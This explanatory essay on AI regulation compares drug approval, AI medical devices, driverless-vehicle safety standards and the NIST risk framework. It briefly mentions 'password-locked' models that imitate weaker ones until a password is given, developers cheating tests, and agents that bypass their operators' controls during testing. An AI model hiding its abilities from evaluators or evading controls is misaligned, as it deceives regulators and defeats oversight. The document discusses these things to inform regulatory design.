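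The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two such trials. If a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of beating a placebo by luck in one trial, its chance of doing so in two independent trials is 1 in 1,600. The law now also lets the agency accept one trial with confirmatory evidence.

The burden of proof is clearest in the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, which lists the grounds for refusing a drug. The FDA must refuse a drug if the tests show that it is unsafe, but also if they do not show that it is safe, if the company has not run all the reasonably applicable tests, or if the agency has too little information to decide. The company therefore loses if the evidence is inconclusive, whereas in a lawsuit over a harmful product the injured person normally does.

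The FDA decides whether a drug is safe enough to approve by weighing its benefits against its risks for the uses named on the label. It may approve a cancer drug that makes patients very ill, but it would not approve a headache tablet with the same side effects. Drugs have no numerical safety threshold like the one for aircraft systems, where the acceptable rate of catastrophic failure is one in a billion.

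A drug can also be approved before its rare side effects are known. By the 3/n rule from the last section, if none of 3,000 trial patients suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If ten million people then take the drug, 10,000 could be affected. This is why companies must keep reporting side effects after approval, and why the FDA can withdraw a drug's approval when new evidence shows that it is unsafe, or suspend the approval immediately if the hazard is imminent.

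### The cost of delay

Critics argue that drug regulators are too cautious because approving a harmful drug draws more attention than delaying a useful one. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified, and their families testify before Congress, but people who die waiting for a useful drug usually never learn that it would have saved them.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the 1962 amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used the record before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments, and compared this with what happened. Introductions fell from an average of about 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman also looked for an offsetting benefit. If the old system had let through many useless drugs, doctors should have stopped prescribing them as they learned more, and the new system should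 have reduced this waste. He found little sign of this, and concluded that the amendments cost patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on prescription drugs.

One of the two main replies to Peltzman is that the law was not the only thing that changed. The number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. In a 1978 study, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas took this into account by comparing the United States with Britain. They found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. So the amendments probably reduced innovation, but by less than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

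The other reply is that many of the older drugs did not work. The 1962 amendments required the FDA to review the drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety evidence alone. Of 3,443 products, the agency eventually found 1,051 ineffective. This is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's view that doctors and patients were already weeding out ineffective drugs. Eguiluz and colleagues reasonably treat the amendments as the foundation of modern drug safety, but they do not estimate how much harm the delays caused.

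Some of the delay is also avoidable. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees that help it hire reviewers, and a review now usually takes six to ten months. The trials can take up to a decade in total. The fees also add to the risk of regulatory capture. In 2024 they supplied $2.4bn of the $4.6bn that the FDA budgeted for the safety of medical products.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the size of the harm it might prevent. Suppose a drug would save 10,000 lives a year if it is safe, but there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden defect that would kill 100,000 people before anyone noticed. Another year of trials that would certainly find the defect would save 5,000 lives on average but lose about 9,500 by delaying the drug, so it would do more harm than good. If the defect could kill a million people, the same year would save 50,000 lives on average, and the delay would be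 worthwhile. People who favour approval for AI mostly have the second kind of case in mind, though nobody has trial data from which to estimate the chance of such a defect in an AI system.

### AI inside medical devices

The FDA already authorizes AI software that reads scans or warns of heart problems. In 1976, Congress set up a system that regulates medical devices according to risk. The riskiest need clinical evidence, much as drugs do. Most moderate-risk devices need only clearance, which requires the maker to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not make it less safe or effective or raise new kinds of safety questions. A device with no equivalent can go through a separate route called De Novo, and later products can then claim equivalence to it.

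In 2018 the FDA used that route to authorise IDx-DR, one of the first AI systems to make a diagnosis without a doctor's interpretation. It examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics, and it gave the right answer for about 87% of those with the disease and 90% of those without. In 2020 the FDA cleared a rival product, EyeArt, by comparison with IDx-DR.

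The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 in mid-2025. About three-quarters were for radiology, and around 97% had come through clearance by similarity. This route is quick, but each new device may differ a little from the one before, and after several steps the latest may have little in common with the product originally tested.

AI raises a further difficulty, because developers want to keep retraining it. Under the ordinary rules, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission. In 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and the FDA published final guidance on using it for AI in December 2024. The maker submits the plan along with the device. It has three parts:

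- a description of the changes that the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for making each change, including the data, the tests and the score that the new version must reach;
- an assessment of the risks and benefits of the changes.

The maker of an eye scanner, for example, might plan to retrain it for a new camera model and promise to release the update only if it still detects at least 85% of cases on a fresh set of images. If the update passes, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. The plan cannot turn the scanner into a test for glaucoma, because that would be a new use. To limit how far similar devices drift from one another, Congress also requires a rival maker that claims its device is similar to compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version later changed under the plan.

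This arrangement combines a performance standard, the passing score, with a process standard, the protocol for retraining and testing. Process rules have also become more important for devices in general. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules for manufacturers have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management. But in January 2026 the agency loosened its guidance on software that recommends a treatment to a doctor. The EU's AI Act will later add duties for AI inside medical devices.

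Whether the FDA can regulate a piece of software depends largely on what the maker intends it for. A program sold to diagnose skin cancer is a medical device, but a general-purpose chatbot that will discuss a photograph of a mole normally is not, unless its maker promotes it for diagnosis. A regulator of frontier models could not rely on intended use to limit which products it covers.

### An FDA for AI

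The idea of an FDA for algorithms dates to at least a 2017 law review article by Andrew Tutt. It gained political support in 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that he supported licensing and risk assessment before release. *Certified Safe*, whose process the last section outlined, is mainly modelled on aviation but takes its broad powers of inspection from both agencies. It also explains why a regulator would want two gates.

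At the first gate, before training, a developer would submit details of the model's design, training data, timetable, safety measures and data-centre security. It would also predict the model's capabilities at several points during training. If the model did much better than predicted, the regulator could demand stronger security or pause the run. The developer would have reason to predict honestly, because underestimating would risk a pause and overestimating would mean paying for unnecessary protection.

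The main reason for acting this early is that a model can be stolen before its release. A finished model's weights can fit in a single file, and whoever copies that file gets the benefit of hundreds of millions of dollars of training.

At the second gate, before release, the regulator would have full access to the model, repeat a sample of the developer's experiments without revealing which ones, and run its own private tests. Any later retraining would require repeating some of the tests, generally while the model stayed in use.

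*Certified Safe* also rates how difficult the obstacles are. It expects secret training runs to be fairly easy to detect because they need enormous data centres. It ranks unauthorised use of a model and the compute threshold, which it sets at 10^26 operations, among the hardest problems. It cites a projection that the cost of training a model with the capabilities expected at that threshold would fall from more than $150m in 2024 to about $1m by 2028. The regulator would then need to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable, but lower it to keep catching dangerous models.

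Developers could also cheat on tests, as Volkswagen did when it fitted 11 million diesel cars with software that cut emissions in the laboratory but not on the road. Researchers have built "password-locked" AI models that imitate a weaker model until someone types the password. A developer could submit such a model for testing, so the regulator would need proof that the model it tested is the one it watched in training and the one the public will use.

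The most prominent doubts come from Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a standard history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they argue that drug approval would fit frontier AI badly if it were simply copied. The product is hard to define, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on its harms, whereas drug approval relies on large samples and well-defined risks. The harms may also spread beyond its users, and several companies may share the work of building and deploying a model.

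Carpenter and Ezell add that the FDA's power comes partly from drug companies having to return with their next product, which gives them a strong incentive not to mislead the agency. *Certified Safe* expects AI developers to have the same incentive, because their models go out of date within about a year. But a review of six to ten months, which is normal for a drug, would take up much of a model's commercial life. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes that the developer and the regulator plan the tests while the model is still training.

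Carpenter and Ezell think that better tests, along with experience of lighter forms of regulation, could overcome some of the problems with approval, and they do not rule it out permanently.

### Which differences defeat approval

An AI model can cause harm before anyone sells it, because someone might steal it or the developer might use it internally, whereas a pill in a warehouse harms nobody. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine internal use for this reason. But drugs can also cause harm before sale. Thalidomide harmed American babies during a trial, and the law now lets the FDA stop a trial before the first patient takes a dose. AI regulators therefore need to require approval at an earlier stage, but the difference does not make approval requirements useless.

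The earlier gate would be harder to enforce, though. A drug trial needs outside doctors and volunteers, who may notice something wrong. A company can use a model internally with only its own staff, and *Certified Safe* relies heavily on whistleblowers to report this use.

A drug is also a stable product. The application lists its ingredients and how the company makes it, and a tablet sold ten years later should be the same. But a developer may retrain an AI model every few weeks, and new tools can make even an unchanged model more capable. A regulator can handle such changes through the change control plan, by approving a range of changes and the tests that each must pass. This works for the eye scanner because the scanner does one job and has a score that anyone can recheck. A regulator can manage changes to a frontier model in the same way to the extent that it has a test worth repeating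 after each change.

Recalls are a more serious difference, and they depend on how the developer releases the model. The FDA got back nearly all of the poisonous elixir by tracing bottles. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw the model everywhere within minutes, which is better than any drug recall. If it publishes the weights, or someone steals them, nobody can get the copies back. The regulator would then lose the power to withdraw a product when experience shows that it is dangerous. That makes the decision before release more important and justifies demanding stronger evidence from developers who plan to publish their weights. The regulator would also have to test what strangers could turn the model into, because they can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

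Drug-style approval would not work for AI, at least as a general certificate of safety, because there is no agreed endpoint. A drug trial can succeed because everyone agrees beforehand on what the drug is for, who will take it and which result counts. No comparable result exists for a model that millions of people use for different purposes, some of them hostile. The drug law's burden of proof would make matters worse. A regulator that must refuse approval whenever it has too little information would have to refuse every frontier model. If political pressure made that impossible, it would end up officially endorsing weak evidence.

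The objection is much weaker against an approval requirement that covers only named dangers, because researchers can set an endpoint for some of these. In 2024 OpenAI gave 50 biology experts and 50 students tasks related to making a biological weapon, and let half of each group use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Those with the model did slightly better, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The study resembled a small drug trial, with a control group and a score, except that a regulator would want the model to make no difference. A government could require larger trials of this kind and set the result above which a developer must add safeguards or withhold the model.

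Such a review would miss dangers that nobody had thought to list, and success on a written task is only indirect evidence of success in a laboratory. Its approval would also have to be worded narrowly. The FDA approves a medicine for the uses on its label, and an AI regulator could likewise certify a model only against the dangers it had tested for. Otherwise, under the bills in Congress that would require government review before release, a developer could present a pass on three tests as proof that its model was safe.

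## Driverless vehicles: a human driver as the benchmark

Governments have come closer to a performance-based standard for driverless vehicles than for any other AI system, because these vehicles do one job that millions of people also do on the same roads, and police record many of the human drivers' crashes. Britain has put the comparison with a human driver into law, and a United Nations forum adopted rules with the same aim in June 2026. But a new vehicle has no crash record, so officials will judge it mainly on its behaviour in tests and on the maker's own safety procedures.

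### Careful and competent drivers in Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must authorise a vehicle before it can drive itself on British roads with nobody monitoring it. The vehicle must be able to travel "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The Act's section *Statement of safety principles* (2024) requires the secretary to write principles for judging what is acceptable. These must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer with these vehicles than without them.

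British courts already used the standard of a careful and competent driver, because a person who drives worse than that can be convicted of careless driving. The Law Commissions, the government's law reform bodies, had considered two alternatives: a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted driverless vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on little else, so the commissions left the choice to ministers.

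The government published its draft principles in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), and set the minimum at the level of careful and competent drivers. The ten principles mostly describe good driving. A vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, spot hazards early, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and respond safely to the emergency services. It should also recognise the limits of what it was designed to do.

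Examiners can test for such behaviour much as they test learner drivers. The agency that runs British driving tests has helped to adapt its assessment framework for driverless vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

Some people had asked for a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department declined because British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results, crash risk varies by type of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. Collision statistics would also come too late, since the secretary has to decide before the vehicles are in service.

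The Act therefore sets a result, but officials will authorise vehicles based on how they behave. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. This is plausible but unproven, and the secretary must check it afterwards in a yearly report on the fleet's performance. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

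### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes standards for features such as brakes, mirrors and crash protection. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, and the agency can investigate and seek recalls afterwards. None of these standards covers how well a vehicle drives itself. A company that fits an automated driving system to an ordinary car needs no federal approval, although some states, including California, require permits.

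Vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals are more likely to need federal permission, because many of the standards assume that somebody is driving. A manufacturer can apply for an exemption on one of four grounds, one of which is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as those that comply. In July 2026 NHTSA granted Zoox the first commercial exemption for a robotaxi. According to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), the exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

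NHTSA used to attach fixed conditions to an exemption, if it attached any. It now issues operating conditions that it can revise as the technology develops, as it explains in its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). This resembles the change control plan for AI medical devices, except that NHTSA approves each expansion instead of a range of changes in advance.

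The agency's main source of information about vehicles in service is a 2021 order that requires companies to report crashes. Between June 2025, when NHTSA narrowed the order, and the end of that year, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving driverless systems and 787 involving driver-assistance systems, which a person must supervise. NHTSA says its follow-up work contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. The reports help it find defects, but judging how safe driverless vehicles are also requires knowing how many miles they drove and how many of the 517 crashes they caused.

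In March 2026 NHTSA began work on its first performance requirements for driverless systems. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be practicable and "stated in objective terms", so the agency could not just copy the phrase "careful and competent". It expects to identify particular driving skills and write repeatable tests for them. A three-year, $5m consortium that includes industry members will gather data for the standards. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reports that manufacturers would certify their own compliance with these standards too, and raises the worry of regulatory capture.

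A bill before the House of Representatives in March 2026 would require companies to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, objected that the government would not have to verify the safety case and might never see it. Land Line's *Expanding autonomous company wants to skip eight safety rules* (2026) quotes the association's president complaining that heavy trucks would run on the "unverified assertions" of companies with money at stake. Truckers also have a financial interest in the outcome, but their objection is sound, because a safety case that no outsider reads adds little to self-certification.

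### The UN rules

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, after about ten years of work. The two sets are largely the same but apply under different treaties. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement, for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle and the other countries in the agreement recognise that approval. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, which also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The United States, China, Japan and European countries voted in favour.

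Neither the UN Regulation nor the global technical regulation had full effect by early December 2026. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months, until the end of January 2027, to object to the UN Regulation, which will take effect only if no more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported at the time of the vote that the rules would come into force in roughly a month. The forum has already established the global technical regulation, but each country still has to bring it into its own law. A country can decline to do so if it gives its reasons in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). China is preparing a national version with more detailed requirements.

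The general standard is again a competent and careful human driver. To show that a system meets it, a manufacturer must do four main things:

- run a safety management system, meaning a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the system's life, and have it audited;
- test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the test methods are credible;
- submit a safety case with its claims, arguments and evidence;
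- monitor the vehicles in service and report on their performance.

The draft rules specify a result, but the evidence that a vehicle achieves it comes mostly from the manufacturer's own process, as it does for aircraft software. The Japanese co-chair of the group that wrote the rules said they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). That description is more accurate than the one from the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026), which praised the draft for its performance-based requirements.

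### How many miles would prove it

In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Under the 3/n rule used for aircraft, the fleet would have to travel 3 divided by the human death rate, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need twelve and a half years.

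That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer if the improvement is modest. If the cars were 20% safer, they would have about 44 deaths over five billion miles, compared with about 55 for human drivers. A count of 44 typically varies by six or seven through chance, so a gap of 11 is barely enough for 95% confidence. The same hundred cars would need almost 230 years to drive that far.

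Injuries are far more common than deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates sooner. The two largest comparisons that the Department for Transport cites both concern Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In the first, Waymo's own researchers compared the crash rate per mile of its cars, driving with nobody behind the wheel, to that of human drivers. The second compared insurance claims and also used data that Waymo supplied.

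| What the study counted | Waymo's miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with serious injuries | 56.7 million | 85% |
| Crashes injuring pedestrians | 56.7 million | 92% |
| Crashes injuring cyclists | 56.7 million | 82% |
| Crashes injuring motorcyclists | 56.7 million | 82% |
| Claims for damage to property | 25.3 million | 88% |
| Claims for injury to people | 25.3 million | 92% |

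The differences are large and consistent across the two measures. Both studies used peer-reviewed methods, but they cover one company in the parts of America where it operates, and the crash study stops in January 2025. They are also not enough to show how the death rate compares with that of human drivers. At the human rate, about 0.6 deaths would be expected over 56.7 million miles, so a fleet with the same death rate would have a 54% chance of covering that distance without a death.

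### Which human driver

The average driver is a lower standard than a careful one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose these drivers cover 10% of all miles and have 5.5 deaths per 100 million miles, while everyone else has 0.6. The average is then 1.09. A vehicle with a rate of 0.9 would beat the average, but its death rate would be 50% higher than that of the drivers who cover the other 90% of miles.

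Whether that vehicle saves lives depends on which drivers it replaces. Deaths per mile fall by 17% if it replaces drivers of all kinds equally, but rise by half if it mostly replaces sober taxi drivers. This gave Britain a good reason to choose the careful driver as its benchmark, but that choice makes safety harder to prove. To show a rate below 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 500 million miles without a death.

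Many people thought even the careful driver was too low a standard. The Department for Transport received 80 responses when it asked for evidence in 2025. Some argued that matching human drivers would mean accepting the present number of deaths, that machines do not get distracted, and that the public will expect more of them. Others, mainly in the industry, replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure it, and that requiring one would delay vehicles that are already safer than most traffic. The department agreed with the industry, partly to stay in line with UN rules. Its position is reasonable for a first standard, as long as the department raises the minimum when the evidence allows.

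Developers can also make their vehicles look safer by choosing a favourable baseline. A company that operates only on city streets in good weather should not compare itself with a national average that includes country roads at night. Official statistics rarely match the conditions in which a particular vehicle operates, and they do not show how many miles careful drivers cover. To get around the missing data on careful drivers, one developer has modelled an ideal driver who is never tired or distracted, but this means it is designing its own benchmark. The British draft limits this freedom by requiring comparisons with unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding drivers in similar places and circumstances. Some respondents also wanted independent scrutiny, and compared the reliance on manufacturers' safety cases unfavourably with drug regulation.

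### New kinds of failure

Driverless vehicles can crash less often than human drivers on average and still create new dangers. Human drivers' mistakes vary, but every car in a fleet runs the same software, so all of them may get the same situation wrong. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about what it called a clear pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes vehicles that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. If an ambulance arrives late and the patient dies, a comparison of crash rates will probably not include the death.

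The benefits may also be unevenly spread. If driverless cars cut deaths among people in cars from 60 to 20 but raised pedestrian deaths from 20 to 30, total deaths would fall from 80 to 50, and the cars would pass a test based only on the average. Many of the British respondents rejected such a trade-off, and the department says that safer roads should not come at the expense of any group. But its draft principle is weaker, because it rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in risk to a group.

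The two objections justify separate tests for known problems, such as the approach of an ambulance, and separate statistics for each group of road users. The British draft includes a principle on emergency services, and NHTSA is reviewing its guidance on the subject. The objections don't justify keeping a much safer vehicle off the road until it has no new faults, because people would die in ordinary crashes in the meantime.

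### Why a general-purpose model has no such benchmark

No single human job matches what a general-purpose AI model does, since it may draft a contract, repair a program and discuss a medical symptom within an hour. A regulator could compare the model with a careful lawyer, programmer and doctor, but would need a separate standard for each. The regulator would also have less data on human performance, because nobody records lawyers' mistakes the way police record crashes.

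AI models also have no good equivalent of the mile. Each mile driven carries roughly similar risk, whereas a million requests for recipes would dilute one request for help with a weapon in any average. For the most serious dangers, a careful and competent human doesn't work as a statistical benchmark. Such a person would never knowingly help a stranger make a biological weapon, so the acceptable rate would be zero, which no finite number of tests without a failure can prove.

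## The US NIST framework and the 2023 executive order

General-purpose AI has no benchmark like the careful driver, so the US government's first general standard for AI describes how a careful organisation manages risk and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency inside the Commerce Department, wrote the standard. NIST also writes computer security guidance that companies around the world follow, but it has no power to inspect or fine them, so its guidance is voluntary unless another authority makes it compulsory.

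Congress asked for an AI framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, after three public workshops and two drafts. It applies to any AI system in any industry.

### Four functions and no pass mark

The framework has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), which together contain 72 recommended outcomes. Users may adopt all 72 or pick the ones that suit them.

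Suppose an employer wants software to rank applications for warehouse jobs. If it follows the framework, it will end up with a file of documents like this:

| Function | What a user does | What the employer's file might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Writes policies, assigns responsibility, trains staff and lists the AI systems in use | The name of the executive responsible, and a procedure for retiring the tool |
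| Map | Describes the system's purpose, the people it affects and the harm it could do, and decides how much risk to tolerate | A warning that the tool may unfairly reject women, and a rule that it must shortlist them at no less than 80% of the rate for men |
| Measure | Tests for each risk before and during use, and notes any risk that the tests cannot measure | A report that the tool shortlisted 30% of men and 25.5% of women on last year's applications |
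| Manage | Decides whether to go ahead, deals with the biggest risks first and plans for failures | A signed decision to use the tool, a way for applicants to appeal, and a plan for switching it off |

The tool shortlists women at 85% of the rate for men, so it meets the employer's rule. Another employer might have set a floor of 90% and rejected the same tool. Both would have followed the framework, because NIST states that the framework does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. Employers must still obey discrimination law. NIST tells them to use any limits that the law or their industry already sets, and to define a reasonable tolerance themselves where there are none.

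The NIST framework covers uses as different as film recommendations and tumour detection, so a single pass mark would make little sense. NIST also reports that experts do not agree on how to measure many AI risks. It concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be much use if nobody can settle what level of risk is tolerable. This is a serious limitation for frontier models, because people disagree most about how much risk of catastrophe to accept.

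NIST also had no evidence that the framework reduces harm. In the 2023 text, it left evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to future work and promised a formal review by 2028.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. A profile adapts the framework's four functions to a particular use. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an online summary, lists the 12 risks the profile covers, including confident falsehoods, leaks of private data and information that could help someone build a weapon. The profile suggests actions for each risk but, like the main framework, lets users decide how much risk to tolerate.

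A company that wants outside recognition can use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews through which a company controls its AI. Much of the work overlaps with NIST's framework, so a company can reuse documents from one for the other. The main difference is that independent auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, whereas NIST offers no certification. The certificate covers the company's management system, much as ISO 13485 certificates do for makers of medical devices. It would show that the employer regularly assesses its hiring tool and acts on the results, but not that the tool treats women fairly.

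### The commitments and the reporting duty

In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had made eight voluntary commitments on AI. Nine more companies joined later. The companies promised, among other things, to have staff and outsiders test models before release, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, to publish what their models could do, and to develop ways of identifying AI-generated content. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that Elon Musk's xAI never publicly signed.

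President Biden went further on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process against attack;
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous.

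The order defined these models by capability, covering those that could, for example, substantially help a non-expert make a biological weapon, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. It also set a compute threshold, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote a replacement. The threshold was 10^26 operations, which Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a few months earlier, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

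Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if a cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

A president normally needs a statute to impose new duties on private companies, and Congress had passed none for frontier AI. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industrial production and collect information from companies for national defence. Critics objected that Congress had written the law to secure military supplies.

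The duty was only to report, so in effect it set a baseline for disclosure. If a company's tests had shown that its model could guide an amateur through making a weapon, the company would have had to tell the government, but the order did not forbid releasing the model.

The order also included a slower plan that would have made NIST's framework compulsory for some organisations. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to work the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Officials then had another 240 days to take steps towards making those guidelines mandatory.

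NIST had to write much of the technical guidance, including on red-team testing. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023 to lead this work. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release.

### Revocation and a new name

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but had not finished it, so the reporting duty lapsed. Some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in the order he rescinded.

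The administration argued that Biden's requirements burdened companies and threatened America's lead in AI. Its later order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes that lead as a source of national and economic security. Biden had argued in his order that the country could not enjoy the benefits of AI without reducing its risks. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop after the 2024 election that companies would face less federal pressure to act in the public interest and that safety would become a lower priority.

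In June 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". It is unclear which standards Lutnick meant, since the institute could not issue binding ones and the reporting duty had already ended.

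Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a real change in priorities, from reducing long-term risk to speed and global competition. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, took the opposite view. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the core mission as unchanged.

The centre's list of tasks supports a view in between, that testing for severe risks survived but the wider public-interest role that Carvao valued largely did not. The centre kept the voluntary testing agreements and still tests whether AI systems can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. But the Commerce Department limited this testing to "demonstrable risks" and gave the centre two new tasks, evaluating the AI systems of foreign adversaries and representing American interests against what the department considers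 burdensome regulation abroad.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Members of Congress have proposed a new federal office for AI.

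### What NIST has published since

Much of NIST's recent work is about measurement. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* reports that the agency issued guidance on the statistics of AI benchmarks early in 2026 because the usual methods often fail to show how uncertain a score is. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes a service launched in July that grades models on data supplied only for the test. Developers cannot train their models on that data beforehand, so the scores should be harder to inflate.

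In November the centre published a draft on measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, such as plan an attack. OpenAI tried to measure this in its 2024 study of biology experts and students. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February. An agreed method would be a step towards a performance standard for uplift.

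In February 2026 NIST began an initiative to support industry-led standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In October NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, released ten practices for responding to agents that bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming that it is contained before the agent resumes work, and notifying the government. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to update its main guidance on responding to security incidents, which dates from before AI agents were common.

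All of these documents are voluntary. In April 2026 NIST announced a profile for critical infrastructure, where Biden's order had set out plans to make the framework compulsory. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the profile as a guide to practices that operators should consider.

NIST is revising the 2023 framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST. The revision will presumably change the Govern function's recommendation that a diverse team inform decisions about risk.

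### Do voluntary standards change anything?

A common criticism of voluntary commitments is that companies promise what they already do. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out that the companies behind the 2023 commitments already tested their models before release, and that the commitments did not specify what the tests would involve or who would run them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on follow-through, scoring all 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%.

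These scores measure disclosure, and companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret, so the 17% may partly reflect undisclosed measures rather than neglect. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise they cannot check. The scores also do not measure how much the companies would have done without the commitments.

The commitments looked fragile after the 2024 election. When FedScoop asked the 16 companies whether they would keep their promises, few clearly said yes. Inflection AI, Scale AI and Nvidia did, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

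Defenders reply that the commitments were quick to arrange and let policymakers see early versions of policies before writing them into law. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports this view alongside its criticism. It is a decent argument for voluntary commitments as a first step, but a poor one for relying on them alone.

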